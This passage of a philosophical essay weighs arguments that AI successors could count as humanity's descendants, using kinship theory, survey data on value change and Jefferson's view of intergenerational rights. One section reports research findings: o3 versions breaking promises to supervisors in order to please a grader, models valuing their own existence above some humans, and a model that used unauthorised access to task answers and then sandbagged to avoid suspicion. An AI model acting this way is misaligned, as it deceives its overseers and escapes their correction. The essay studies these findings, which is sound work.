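where *c* is the cost to the helper's reproduction, *b* is the benefit to the relative's, and *r* is how closely the two are related. *Your Evolved Intuitions* illustrates it with a man who could drown saving his brothers. Full brothers have an *r* of ½, so dying for one brother costs one life and gains the equivalent of half a life, which selection does not favour. Dying for three gains one and a half, which it does. For an AI *r* is 0, and no benefit to the AI, however large, could justify any cost. Hanson would presumably want *r* to include cultural likeness, and a well-read AI might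 then be closer to us than some cousins. But nobody knows how to measure that, and the rule depends on how often relatives carry copies of the same gene.

One of Hanson's readers asked him to consider animals that adopt infants at random from their whole population. These animals would raise plenty of young, but selection would not favour the habit, because the adopted infants would be no more likely than others to carry the genes for it. This argument applies less well to people, because parents could teach their adopted children to adopt, and Hanson has this sort of inheritance in mind.

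Hanson's best defence does not depend on deriving a duty from evolution. He can argue that our fear of AIs is itself an evolved reaction, suited to hostile strangers, and that it misfires here. That would be a good reason to distrust an instinctive fear of AIs. But the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, replies that some kinds of difference do warrant fear. If Bob likes murder and you don't, you are not prejudiced for worrying when Bob gets power. Carlsmith also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs trained to fit into the human economy will have values like ours.

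### Particular children and living rivals

Another reader of Hanson's observed that people rarely care about descendants just because they are descendants. They care about particular people they know, and about humanity because of what humans share. Yet people also put money in trust for grandchildren who haven't been conceived, and couples decide to have a baby before there is a particular child to love. People might likewise become attached to AIs after the AIs exist. One participant in an online discussion of successionism wanted to meet any successors first, to see whether they brought the same joy as a child at play. That sounds sensible, although a company could design a product to pass this test, and the resulting affection would have little to do with descent.

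Hanson has more trouble explaining why AIs will not become rivals. Unless the handover is very sudden, humans and AIs will share the world for years, competing for work, electricity and authority, and AIs will then be the kind of rivals he thinks evolved creatures are wary of. His best answer, in *AI is Acceleration*, is that children have always lived alongside their ancestors, grown more capable than them and ended up winning most conflicts with them, yet parents have still made great sacrifices for them. He argues that longer lives and faster cultural change have not altered this, and that to stop AIs from surpassing us and winning most conflicts with us, we would need powers over our descendants that no earlier generation had.

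This is a strong reply to the view that living at the same time is enough to make two groups rivals. But the old do not lose to the young the way a country loses a war. Votes and family ties protect the retired. The young also have a selfish reason to treat them well, because they will be old themselves in a few decades, but an AI that never grows old would not have that reason.

A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that AIs may not act as a single group. Clever people could gang up on everyone else, but they don't, because they have little in common besides being clever. AIs planning a coup would have to recruit others, any of which might expose the plan. Humans might then find allies among the AIs, as the old do among the young. A second commenter doubted that this would help us much if the AIs' goals were bad. The history of the Americas gives some support to this doubt, since the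 European powers fought one another for centuries and the native peoples lost land to all of them.

### The chimpanzees and the llamas

Nina Panickssery, an AI researcher who opposes successionism out of loyalty to her own kind, contrasts two ways in which chimpanzees might be succeeded by a more intelligent species, and finds only the first acceptable. In the first, chimpanzees evolve into humans (in reality, the two share an ancestor). Each generation gives birth to the next and endorses it, and there is no particular moment when the chimpanzees are replaced. In the second, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas eventually become very intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet.

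The stories differ in several ways, so it helps to change one thing at a time. If the llamas sterilised nobody and the chimpanzees simply lost interest in breeding, the story would be much less horrifying. If the clever newcomers were instead the chimpanzees' own mutant children, and they sterilised all the ordinary chimpanzees, the story would be about as bad as the original llama version, even though the newcomers were still descendants. So the sterilisation seems to explain more of our reaction than the ancestry does. In the llama story without sterilisation, the remaining regret is the end of the chimpanzee line, which will matter a great deal to someone with Panickssery's loyalties and perhaps very little to someone without them.

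The llamas, as she describes them, have also learned nothing from chimpanzee culture. AIs have learned from vast amounts of human writing, so a closer parallel would be llamas that grew up hearing chimpanzee stories and could recite chimpanzee law. Under Hanson's definition, those llamas would be descendants of the chimpanzees.

The real path from apes to humans was also less gentle than the first story. Hughes (2026) notes in *Agar Was Right, Just Not About Posthumans* that our ancestors murdered and absorbed many other hominids. No ape approved of what its descendants would become a million years later, so if a succession is acceptable only when each generation endorses the next, ordinary evolution was unacceptable too.

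Panickssery might still accept descendants who are not biological. She thinks it might be fine if a computer simulated her family and their descendants evolving at enormous speed, provided that every generation in between lived a full life. She is unsure about editing herself, gene by gene, into her own remote descendant, but leans towards accepting it if she could reflect on and approve each step. She does not believe that anyone is building AI in this way. Her answers suggest that she wants an unbroken chain in which each person matters for their own sake and not just as a means to the next. That would exclude an AI trained from scratch, though it might include a brain copied into software.

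### What makes someone a child

Human families already include children who lack some of the usual ties, and technology may create more such cases. The table compares what several kinds of heir receive from their predecessors.

| Heir | Genes | Culture | Upbringing by particular people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopted child | From other humans | Yes | Yes |
| Student | From other humans | In part | In part |
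| Emulated human brain | None, though genes built the original | Yes | Yes, before the copying |
| Gene-edited human | Mostly inherited | Yes | Yes |
| AI trained on human writing | None | Much of it | No |

Adoption is the best example for Hanson's view that AIs would be our descendants. An adopted daughter gets none of her DNA from the parents who raise her and is no less their child, so AIs' lack of our genes is not enough to rule them out. But she is their child because they took her in and brought her up. She is also the biological daughter of other humans, so adoption moves a child between families without changing humanity's line of descent.

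Students are the closest parallel to present AIs, since they inherit ideas from their teachers without being raised by them. A professor may be proud when a student overturns her theory, and may even regard him as her true heir. But if he then took over her home, the fact that he had learned so much from her would hardly excuse it.

An emulated brain would be a computer model of a particular person's brain, accurate enough to think and remember as that person does. Spinney (2026), in *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead. But an emulation of a mother would remember her son's birth and presumably still love him, so it would be more like a continuation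 of her, or a twin, than a child. A society that replaced births with uploads would keep the same people indefinitely and have no next generation.

For gene-edited humans, family and social ties seem to matter more than exact genes. Hughes imagines a dementia patient whose doctors give her a brain implant and later alter her genes so that she ages more slowly. She is still someone's daughter, and she still votes, pays taxes and grieves. Enhanced people join existing families and institutions one at a time, whereas he expects superintelligent machines to arrive all at once and to be opaque even to their makers. He would admit machine minds to the political community only gradually, as they earned trust. Erik Hoel is stricter, arguing in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future* that the future has moral worth for us only if we can recognise it as human. On that view, even our biological descendants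 could lose their moral worth for us if they became something like a single mind the size of a planet.

Shared DNA therefore seems to be the least morally important feature of parenthood. Upbringing matters more, because it creates love and trust between parent and child, but it is also the feature AIs have the weakest claim to. Ford (2026), in *What should AI be to us?*, quotes Pope Leo XIV's judgement that AIs "do not mature through relationships". Companies do correct their models' behaviour over many exchanges, but that is more like schooling in a very large institution than like being raised by parents. This might change if people lived with the same AI for decades.

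Whoever brings a needy creature into the world owes it care, whatever it is made of, so if AIs can suffer, their makers owe them care. But parents who must feed their children, teach them and eventually let them go don't also have to give up their home to them. Doing so can even be unwise, as it was for King Lear when he gave his kingdom to his daughters Goneril and Regan. *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development* (2026) treats the family as only one of several partial analogies for our dealings with advanced AI, alongside our treatment of animals and imagined meetings with extraterrestrials. We might owe animals kindness and extraterrestrials fair dealing without having to hand over the Earth to them.

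Some people who could accept AI successors do not require them to be our kin. Scott Alexander writes in *Should The Future Be Human?* (2024) that he would be more willing to give way to AIs that were conscious, existed as distinct individuals, cared about art and philosophy, and did not replace us by force. Aliens could also meet these conditions, so none of them requires kinship with humans.

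## How far values change between generations, and how far AI values might differ

Premise 3 is that AI values would differ from ours no more than those of our distant human descendants would. This could be true because AIs will be much like us, or because our human descendants will be very unlike us. Hanson believes both to some degree, but his more unusual argument is that our descendants would not have shared our values even without AI. He thinks that fear of AI is mostly fear of the future, which people usually avoid by treating strange futures as science fiction, but that chatbots have made one such future vivid and people recoil from it.

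He assumes that human beings are culturally very plastic, as anthropologists have shown in detail. He also assumes that cultures have changed greatly over the past 100,000 years, at rates that roughly track technological and economic change, and that those rates will probably rise more than fiftyfold within the next century or so.

### Five hundred years in a decade

At fifty times today's pace, a decade would bring 500 years of change. On Hanson's assumptions, that is more than has happened since 1526, because change was slower than it is now for most of that period. He also imagines a decade with a thousand years of change, which would require a pace one hundred times today's.

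Hanson defended these ideas in recorded conversations with several people who worry about AI. The game designer Frank Lantz edited and compressed the conversations for *Tales from the Drift Wars*, so the wording is often his own. In Lantz's version, Hanson says that the world economy now doubles about every 15 years. The table uses that figure and Hanson's assumption that values change in step with the economy.

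| Speed relative to today | Time for the economy to double | Years of change in a decade | Years of change in a 30-year generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 years | 10 | 30 |
| 5 | 3 years | 50 | 150 |
| 15 | 1 year | 150 | 450 |
| 50 | 3.6 months | 500 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 1.8 months | 1,000 | 3,000 |

Hanson told Mowshowitz, the critic of handover plans, that the economy could double every year, fifteen times today's speed but well short of fifty times, and we would still be adapting. When Mowshowitz asked who "we" were, Hanson said he meant whoever dominates the economy. If AIs dominate it, "we" could adapt very well while nearly every human was left behind.

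The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested to Hanson that people can accept each generation changing by 1 per cent, even if the changes eventually add up to a very different world. If change were fifty times faster, one generation would go through fifty such steps and keep 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60 per cent, of what it started with. Parents would then face a difference of about 40 per cent instead of the 1 per cent they could accept.

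The forum post *2012 Robin Hanson comment on "Intelligence Explosion"* reprints Hanson's reply to the AI risk writers Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. Hanson argued that because change has sped up while lives have not become shorter, each person lives through more change, and old people increasingly share the world with younger people who are more powerful and whose values they dislike. Muehlhauser and Salamon had warned that we could offer nothing to machines that outdid us at everything, and that such machines might destroy what we value as a side effect. Hanson quoted their warning with "descendants" in place of "machines" and "AI", to show that the problem did not depend on our successors being machines or being intelligent. He used the term "value totalitarians" for people who would hold back progress until they could fix their descendants' values.

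The altered warning makes sense, but it is much less believable than the original. One reply to the post points out that humans have rarely had both the ability and the desire to exterminate their ancestors.

The assumption that values change in step with the economy is also shaky. Hanson says the economy took about 1,000 years to double a few centuries ago. It now takes about 15, so growth is about 67 times faster. If values had sped up as much, they would have changed about as much in the past ten years as they did in 670 years of the farming era. That is longer than the time from the Norman Conquest to the execution of Charles I, which included the Reformation, and hardly anyone would say values changed that much between 2016 and 2026. Hanson does say "roughly", but if growth became 50 times faster and values sped up only a tenth as much, a decade would bring 50 years of change at today's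 pace. Values have changed a lot since 1976, and plenty of people have lived through that change without feeling that anybody had taken the world away from them.

### What Grace and Mowshowitz think has lasted

Katja Grace, an AI researcher, doubted that human values had changed so much. She thought that instrumental values, which people hold as a means to something else, change while core values, such as the experience of happiness, hardly do. For example, she would not mind losing her taste for broccoli so long as she still ate food she liked. Hanson replied that the ancients cared much less about happiness than we do.

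That is too strong. Aristotle held that happiness is the highest good, though he meant living well more than feeling good, and the Epicureans taught for centuries that pleasure is what matters. Hanson has a better case on sex, family, work and religion, where nobody disputes that there have been large changes.

Hanson also questioned whether Grace could tell her core values from the rest. When she said that she would dislike a future of AIs that only wanted profit, he replied that people already want profit. She thought they wanted it so that others would like them. Hanson said that people do not know whether they want money to be liked or want to be liked for the money, and that she could hardly fault an AI's motives when she was unsure of her own. Grace agreed that she was uncertain, but was still sure that a world in which nothing happened except a number going up in a ledger would lack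 whatever she cared about.

Grace's answer seems right because people can be unsure exactly what they value and still know that some things fall far outside it. I might not know exactly why I love my friends, for example, but I know that a spreadsheet is no substitute for them.

Hanson's most interesting challenge is that he sees no principle for deciding how broadly to describe a value. Someone may not mind if a particular song is forgotten, provided people still like hip hop. They may not mind losing hip hop if there is still music, or losing music if somebody still enjoys something difficult and expressive. Our own grandchildren will not share our values if we describe them narrowly, but a great many imaginable AIs will if we describe them broadly enough. Premise 3 can therefore look true or false depending on a choice that neither side usually states. Still, some levels of description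 are more sensible than others, and Hanson has his own preference. He told Mowshowitz that he would be disappointed if AIs filled the universe with something entirely uniform, because he hopes for complexity, with many parts interacting.

Mowshowitz asked instead what people from the past would think of us. He expected an ancient Greek or Egyptian to recover from the shock and find much to admire, and he thought most people of the past would, on reflection, accept the end of slavery. Hanson replied that they would hate that we have dropped their gods and family lines, answer back to our elders, are promiscuous and self-indulgent, and put romance before duty. Mowshowitz said that much of what past people did had been practical. For example, they worshipped Apollo to get something from him, and would stop once they saw that it made no difference. Hanson doubted that their attitudes to marriage,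 war or death had been practical in this way.

We can't ask the ancient Greeks whether they would accept our values on reflection. The test is also somewhat biased in our favor, because we judge what our ancestors would accept using the values that displaced theirs. An AI that had replaced us might be equally confident that we would have accepted its values.

Mowshowitz's second version avoids this difficulty because it relies on his own values. He would not be delighted by a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC, or of most other human civilisations, but he would be mostly fine with it. He took this to show that something about physical, biological humans keeps their ways of adapting within bounds he can accept. If he is right, human values can change a lot and remain tolerable to most humans. Hanson had asked Grace to agree that human values *could* change to any degree, given enough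 time. Premise 3 needs more than that, because it compares what AIs would be like with what our human descendants would be like.

### How human populations change their minds

Hanson also told Mowshowitz that argument seldom changes people's values, and that people mostly go along with changes in the world around them. Survey researchers have found that adults' values change surprisingly little in either way.

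In 1972, more than 40 per cent of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Three decades later, so few did that the General Social Survey, a long-running national poll, stopped asking about it. Support could have fallen because people changed their minds, or because supporters of the ban died and left a population that had grown up without it. Sociologists call the second process cohort replacement, a cohort being the people born at about the same time. *The Cohort as a Concept in the Study of Social Change* (Ryder 1985, first published in 1965) calls this "demographic metabolism" and argues that new cohorts threaten a society's stability but also give it a chance to transform itself.

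*Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (Kiley and Vaisey, 2020) examines how often adults really change their minds. It uses General Social Survey interviews that put the same questions to the same people three times, about two years apart, between 2006 and 2014. The test looks at people who gave a new answer in the second interview. If they had truly changed their minds, most should have kept the new answer in the third. If the new answer was a slip or a passing mood, they should have been as likely to return to the old answer as to keep the new one.

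One question was whether a woman who had been raped should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it in all three interviews, 257 changed their answer between the first and second. By chance alone, about 129 of them would have given the new answer again in the third, and 147 did. This suggests that about 18 people, less than 1 per cent of the sample, changed their minds for good.

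This was typical. Of 183 questions about attitudes and behaviour, 75 showed no sign of lasting change, and no question showed it in more than 5 per cent of people. Gay rights stood out because all six questions about it showed some lasting change. *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) analysed the same interviews with a different statistical method. Fixed dispositions fitted better in 71 per cent of 536 cases, and lasting change in 16 per cent. Lasting change fitted better in every set of interviews for only three questions. These were about reading a newspaper, going to bars and having a gun in the house, which are habits and possessions more than beliefs.

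Four years is a short time for detecting changes in people's outlook. Lersch's *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) used six much longer-running panels and a model that allows for change after events such as becoming a parent. He found that adults do change, but only a little compared with the lasting differences between people.

The pattern is not peculiar to Americans. Restrepo Ochoa and Vaisey (2024), in *Opinions on hard-to-discuss topics change more via cohort replacement*, examined 56 questions that the World Values Survey asked in eight countries between 1981 and 2020. For each question they calculated

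τ = (variation explained by birth cohort alone) ÷ (variation explained by birth cohort and survey year together)

A τ near 1 means that birth year is enough to account for the change in attitudes, as it would be if people never changed their minds after youth. A τ near 0 means that attitudes shifted together at all ages. τ tended to be higher for topics that people find hard to discuss, perhaps because people who avoid a subject seldom hear a reason to reconsider it. Large changes of any kind were uncommon over the four decades, and attitudes to homosexuality changed most consistently.

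These findings cast doubt on Hanson's third assumption, which requires values to change fifty times faster. If adulthood lasts 60 years and the population is stable, about 17 per cent of adults die and are replaced each decade. Even if everyone who died had held some value and every newcomer rejected it, support for it would fall by only 17 points unless other adults changed their minds too. Replacement alone could hardly give ordinary humans 500 years of change in ten years. AI developers, however, can release a new model every few months. So the acceleration that is supposed to make our human descendants as strange as AIs would be much easier for AIs than for humans.

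Hanson could reply that adults did change their views on gay rights, and Vaisey and Kiley accept that major public events can change people's views permanently. An economy that doubled every few months would be such an event. But the years from 2006 to 2014 included the worst recession since the 1930s, and few survey answers showed its effects, apart from those about banks, jobs and the government.

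Multiplying today's rate by fifty also assumes that values keep moving in one direction, and some do not. *Does support for the legal right to an abortion differ across generations in the United States?* (2026) found little difference between generations and more between survey years. American opinion became more conservative under Reagan, more liberal for much of the 1990s, more conservative again around the turn of the century, and then slowly more liberal. If a value moves at random, its typical distance from where it started grows with the square root of time, so in fifty times as long it would move only about seven times as far (√50 ≈ 7.1). Values that move this way would change much less than the figure of 500 years suggests, though secularisation and a few other trends have been steadier.

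People within a generation also disagree about values, and some young people would agree with older people's complaints about the young. Cox and Hammond (2025), in *Individuality and Moral Behavior*, found that Americans under 30 put more weight on autonomy and self-expression than their elders do, but that young women were more permissive than young men about a range of behaviour.

### What parents pass on

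Cohort replacement can change a society's values because children share their parents' attitudes only to a moderate extent. *The apple does not fall far from the tree, or does it?* (Degner and Dalege, 2013) pooled 131 studies with over 45,000 parent-child pairs and found a medium-sized correlation between their attitudes towards other social groups. A medium correlation is conventionally about 0.3, which would mean that parents' attitudes account for about 9 per cent (0.3²) of the variation among children. The result also depended on whether parents reported their own attitudes or children reported them, and children may misjudge what their parents think.

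Some of this likeness comes from genes and so is not evidence of successful teaching. Comparing adoptive and biological families helps separate the effects of genes and upbringing. In *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes in Adoptive and Biological Families*, Willoughby and colleagues studied 394 such families whose children were over 30. They report that both parents had passed on most of the seven political attitudes measured, partly through genes and partly by other means. So upbringing can still affect people's political attitudes long after they leave home.

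Parents' influence on their children varies by attitude. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) examined 1,440 German families with twins. Beyond passing on their genes, parents significantly influenced whether their children valued order and convention, but not whether the children thought some groups should rank above others. A 2026 study of 1,055 parent-child pairs, summarised by the medical education site Omnicuris, found that family mattered a good deal but that the wider social climate also played a significant part as the children became adults.

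Parents only partly succeed in passing on their values, even though they try hard, share half their genes with the child and live in the same house for eighteen years. Supporters of premise 3 can fairly say that nobody should expect more from AI developers. But parents and children can agree on a great deal even when the correlation between their measured values is low. A mother who votes for the left and a son who votes for the right may both love their families, hate being humiliated and think it wrong to torture a cat. Surveys leave out these shared values, which people would most mind losing, because nearly everyone gives the same answer.

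### What is known about the values of AIs

Nobody can yet study an AI that runs the world. Researchers can only question and test the models that exist.

In some respects these models resemble particular groups of humans. Mohammad Atari, Joseph Henrich and colleagues found in 2023 that the psychological responses of OpenAI's GPT were most like those of people in rich Western societies, and that the likeness fell sharply with a country's cultural distance from the United States (a correlation of −0.70). An American graduate might therefore find such a model's values closer to his own than a Pakistani farmer's are. The farmer would find the model about as foreign as the graduate. Whether AI values would be close to "ours", as premise 3 holds, therefore depends a great deal on whose values "ours" refers to.

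It is less clear that the models hold these values steadily. Mantas Mazeika and colleagues argued in *Utility Engineering* (2025) that as models grow larger, their choices between outcomes become more consistent, as if they had a settled scale of preferences. Some of the preferences they found were unwelcome, such as valuing the model's own existence above that of some humans. But Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found in the same year that models' answers to cultural questions were unstable when the researchers changed only the format of the questions. People are inconsistent too, as the 257 switchers on the abortion question show, but they tend to return to their original view. It is uncertain whether a language model has a stable view to return to. Developers have since replaced all of these models, which is another reason not to rely on the details.

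AI companies deliberately shape their models' values. In *Claude's new constitution*, published in January 2026, Anthropic describes the character it wants its AI, Claude, to have, and it uses the document in training. An earlier version listed separate principles, but this one mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, with firm rules for a few very dangerous matters. It generally ranks not undermining human oversight above Claude's other aims, because training may have given Claude flawed values without anyone noticing. Parents also give their children reasons for how to act, but few write down in advance that a child should accept correction because its values may be flawed.

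An experiment at Apollo Research and OpenAI gives some reason for that caution. Much of a modern model's training is reinforcement learning, in which an automatic grader scores what the model does and the training strengthens whatever scores well. A model might learn the behaviour its developers intended, or it might learn to work out what the grader rewards and do that. The two look the same as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

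Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to distinguish models that seek reward from models that follow their developers. They made two copies of a model and trained each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and a company leadership that preferred honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. Both copies had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to a supervisor and breaking it to get a task done. A model that followed its developers would side with the leadership in either case.

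The researchers used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run. The early version broke its promise 40 per cent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded finishing, and 24 per cent when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87 and 9 per cent. The gap grew from 16 points to 78, so more training made the model much more responsive to its beliefs about the grader. Later versions also followed the grader's preferences over those of users or developers more often in trivial matters of coding style.

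These versions of o3 had received no safety training, so the figures do not describe the model that OpenAI sold. The figures also vary with the task. But the researchers list similar signs in other companies' models. Anthropic documented one case in which a model gained unauthorised access to a task's answers and deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

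The method also bears on Hanson's challenge to Grace, that nobody can fault an AI's motives while being so confused about their own. Højmark and colleagues changed one of the model's beliefs and watched whether its behaviour followed, so they did not need to know the model's deepest values or their own. The same test would be instructive to run on people. Plenty of employees would break a promise to a supervisor if they learned that their bonus depended on breaking it, and until somebody compares people with the model, we cannot say that 78 points is outside the human range.

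### Upbringing and training

Hanson thinks training AIs is much like bringing up children. We put children under pressure to act as if they had our values, and in time they come to have them. Companies put AIs under the same pressure, because AIs that act as if they shared our values sell, so he expects the same result.

In some ways, developers are better placed to shape a model's values than parents are to shape a child's. They can decide nearly everything a model learns from, test it thousands of times and, unlike parents, go back to an earlier version if they dislike the result. The model also has no schoolfriends to contradict what developers teach it, although text from the internet may.

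But parents have the advantage that babies are born disposed to love the people who look after them, to mind being left out and, a little later, to feel ashamed. When a mother scolds her daughter for lying, the daughter already cares what her mother thinks of her. She may learn only to avoid being caught, as many children do for a while, but most children end up with at least some dislike of lying. It is an open question whether the same pressure on a system without those dispositions produces honesty or only close attention to the grader, and the o3 results are evidence that it can produce the latter.

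Hanson could accept all this and reply that people seek approval too. He asked Grace whether she would be horrified to learn that a wish for respect and status explained most of her own behaviour. But people seek approval from one another and need it all their lives. A grader has power over a model only while it can affect something the model values. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model that behaves well to satisfy its graders may have no reason to continue once they are gone or powerless. After AI succession, by definition, the humans who did the grading are no longer in control.

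### Shared biology and human roles

Critics of premise 3 most often appeal to biology. In every known human society, people had much the same brain, began as helpless infants, got hungry, fell in love and feared death. Grace suggested that this limits how human values can change but would not limit an AI's. A commenter on Hanson's 2012 reply, quoting a well-worn joke among people who worry about AI, told him that he had no idea how big "mindspace" is. The commenter thought past quarrels about which god to worship or which enemies to kill were trivial compared with the difference between wanting people on Earth and wanting to convert the Earth and its occupants into computing material.

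The twin studies measure why people differ, such as why one German is more authoritarian than another. They leave out whatever all Germans share, so they can't show how much biology keeps human values similar. Better evidence comes from the range of societies that have existed. That range is very wide and includes societies that practiced human sacrifice, but there has never been a people who were indifferent to their own children's survival or who wanted only to increase a number in a ledger. This gives the critics some support, though it covers only humans with unaltered genes. Hanson expects that genetic engineering would widen the range.

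His main answer is that AIs will not be drawn at random from all possible minds. Companies are building them to do jobs that humans do now, among human colleagues and customers, and he expects those roles to shape them as they shape us. He thinks an AI that cared only about paperclips is unrealistic, because no competitive environment would favour it. He expects future AIs to continue our old disputes, such as Plato against Aristotle, and to feel as strongly about them as our grandchildren would. *Robin Hanson and I talk about AI risk*, a critic's account of a conversation with him, replies that present training is far from producing anything like a well-behaved human. The critic adds that a digital copy of a real person might be humanlike enough, but nobody has one.

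The argument from roles is strongest for the next few years, when AIs will have human customers who can take their business elsewhere. It weakens as AIs come to deal mainly with other AIs, as they presumably would after succession. Hanson's own theory also suggests that it will weaken. He is most confident in predicting that our descendants will be adapted to their circumstances, and he says that many of our values last because they serve some purpose in ours. Parental love, for example, serves a purpose in a species whose young cannot feed themselves for years, but a mind that reproduces by copying a file has no such young. If values depend on the purposes they serve, those that come from having a body should fade in beings without one. These include many of the values shared by human societies with very different religions.

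Hanson replies that evolution also preserves things by accident. Cities stay where they are long after the reason for choosing the site has gone, and programmers keep using old languages because so much depends on them. AIs might keep some of our values as a similar legacy, and he told Mowshowitz that a larger economy would have room for more such legacies. This is possible, and probably the best hope for anyone who wants premise 3 to be true. But London stayed on the Thames because each generation of its inhabitants needed a city somewhere and already had one there. AIs would have to need something like friendship or parental love before it could matter to them that a human version already existed.

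## Whether a generation may control what its successors value

Someone could give up the premise that AI values would be close to ours and still defend AI succession by relying on premise 4, that no generation is entitled to fix the values of its successors. They could argue that even if AIs turn out to want very different things, we have no more right to decide their values than our great-grandparents had to decide ours. People have argued over this premise for centuries, mostly in connection with debts, land and constitutions.

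### What the dead may ask of the living

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison* (September 1789), Jefferson asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. He thought not, because the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living". A usufruct is a right to use something and keep what it produces, without using it up. Jefferson argued that when a man dies, his land stops being his, and whoever has it next holds it under the laws of the living rather than by the dead man's authority.

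Jefferson calculated how long a generation's authority lasts. Using a French table of ages at death, he found that half the adults alive at a given time would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, or about 19 years. The survivors among those who passed a law would then no longer be a majority, so he concluded that every law, constitution and public debt should lapse after 19 years. Enforcing one for longer, he wrote, is "an act of force and not of right". He imagined that earlier kings had borrowed so much from Genoa that the interest equalled all the rent in France, and asked whether the French would then have to leave their country to the bankers.

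*Intergenerational Justice in the United States Constitution* includes Madison's reply to Jefferson, which argued that nature gives the living only the earth in its natural state. Whatever earlier generations have added to it creates "a charge against the living", who enjoy the benefit and can pay for it only by doing what the dead wanted. The two men may have had different cases in mind. If a king borrows money for banquets, the next generation inherits only the debt, but if he drains a marsh, it can still farm the land. If Madison is right, AIs that took over our cities and power stations, after learning most of what they know from our books, would owe humanity a great deal.

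Jefferson's principle supports AI succession less than it first seems to. If the living have only the use of the earth, they can't give it away permanently. Jefferson compared people who had paid for hereditary privileges to "bona fide purchasers of what the seller had no right to convey". If one generation gave AIs the world permanently, those AIs would be in the same position towards the humans born afterwards.

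He also thought that some things should stay fixed. In 1824 Jefferson told the English reformer John Cartwright that nothing is unchangeable "but the inherent and unalienable rights of man". On those terms, successors could rewrite every law we have, but they could not take away the rights of the people living under them. (Jefferson owned slaves, so he did not extend these rights to everyone on his own land.)

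### Death and new beginnings

The philosopher Hans Jonas went further and defended dying itself. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1972), he considered what would happen if biologists learned to stop people ageing. There would be less and less room for children, and in the extreme case the world would contain only old people who already knew one another. He thought that death makes room for people who see the world "for the first time and with new eyes", and that these new beginnings might save mankind from boredom and routine. He admitted to a bias and said that he was only raising the question. He was bolder in his 1991 lecture *The Burden and Blessing of Mortality*, where he called the constant possibility of dying a burden and the certainty of dying eventually a blessing.

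Developers release new AI models every few months, but a new model does not offer a new beginning in the way that a child does. It has read much of what humans have written, so it is not seeing the world for the first time as a child is, and a million copies of it add only one newcomer. Jonas would also have rejected replacing humans with AIs. He wanted every policy to be "compatible with the permanence of genuine human life", so his defense of individual death assumed that the human race would carry on.

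Jonas does give premise 4 some support elsewhere in the essay. When he discusses the genetic design of future people, he asks who would decide what they should be like, by what standards, and on the basis of what knowledge. People who choose the character of an AI that may one day run the world ought to be able to answer the same questions.

### Nostalgebraist's charge and McKenzie's replies

In May 2024 the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist applied these ideas to the fear of AI. *Being against involuntary death and being open to change are compatible* (McKenzie, 2024), the fullest reply, quotes the main claims. Nostalgebraist argues that "AI doomerism", the belief that AI will probably destroy us, grew out of the transhumanist hope of abolishing death. Every generation so far has died and left the world to its children, "biological or otherwise", and to its students and protégés. People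 who hope never to die look forward to a future where they don't have to do this. In nostalgebraist's view, they want to "strangle posterity" and "freeze time in place", and their horror of AI successors comes from the same refusal to let go.

By Jefferson's reasoning, today's laws would lapse once half of today's adults had died. If everyone died at 80, that would take about 30 years (59 ÷ 2). If medicine held everyone's annual risk of death at 0.07 per cent, as in Bostrom's model, it would take about 990 years (ln 2 ÷ 0.0007). At that risk, fewer than 1 per cent of adults would die each decade, compared with about 17 per cent in a stable population with ordinary lifespans. If a society depended on cohort replacement to change its attitudes, they would hardly change.

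However, the charge explains only some people's fear of AI. A grandmother who expects to die at 85 and wants her grandchildren to have the world can fear AI without refusing to let go of anything. Even if someone's fear of AI began with a fear of death, that would not show the fear was mistaken.

In one of his four replies to nostalgebraist, McKenzie points out that past generations did not all expect to die, because belief in an afterlife was common in ancient Egypt and Christian Europe and still is in much of the world. This is true but mostly irrelevant, because nostalgebraist says every generation has given up control of this world, which few believers in heaven expected to keep. A medieval king who expected to live forever in heaven still had to leave his throne to his son, and he may have worried a good deal about what his son would do with it.

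McKenzie also thinks it ridiculous that our descendants will be so different from us that any AI would do just as well. He finds many historical authors easy to relate to, and names Francis Bacon, Benjamin Franklin and the surgeon John Hunter. These examples are weak evidence, since all three were English-speaking men interested in science, like many of McKenzie's own readers. His better evidence is that people still have nearly the same DNA and still develop in the womb. But here he is replying to premise 3. Someone could still believe that we have no right to control our successors, however strange they turn out to be.

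McKenzie argues that societies can change without deaths because people can change their minds, as many did about gay marriage and civil rights, and because medicine may one day keep old brains flexible. Survey evidence is mostly against him on whether people change their minds, although gay rights is an exception. One of his readers added that someone with centuries ahead has more reason to try new ideas, since they have longer to benefit from the good ones. Another observed that companies also grow cautious with age because they have more to lose, even though they don't age biologically. So a cure for ageing might slow cultural change even if it kept everyone's brain young, which would be a real harm, though far less serious than stopping change altogether.

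Finally, McKenzie says that our children are human beings and AIs are not, and that earlier generations would have fought against AIs replacing all humans, including their own children. I think this is his strongest reply, because nostalgebraist's argument appeals to what every generation has had to accept. Those generations accepted that their children would take over, but none regarded conquest by strangers as the same thing. Still, earlier generations would also have fought against votes for women, so we can't settle who should inherit the world by asking what they would have resisted.

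McKenzie's overall conclusion, that one can oppose involuntary death and still welcome change, seems right. Someone could live to 900 and still retire from public office at 65. Later generations suffer when people hold on to power and property. A society of very long-lived people could pass laws against that, although the people with the most to lose from those laws would be voting on them.

### The child with an off button

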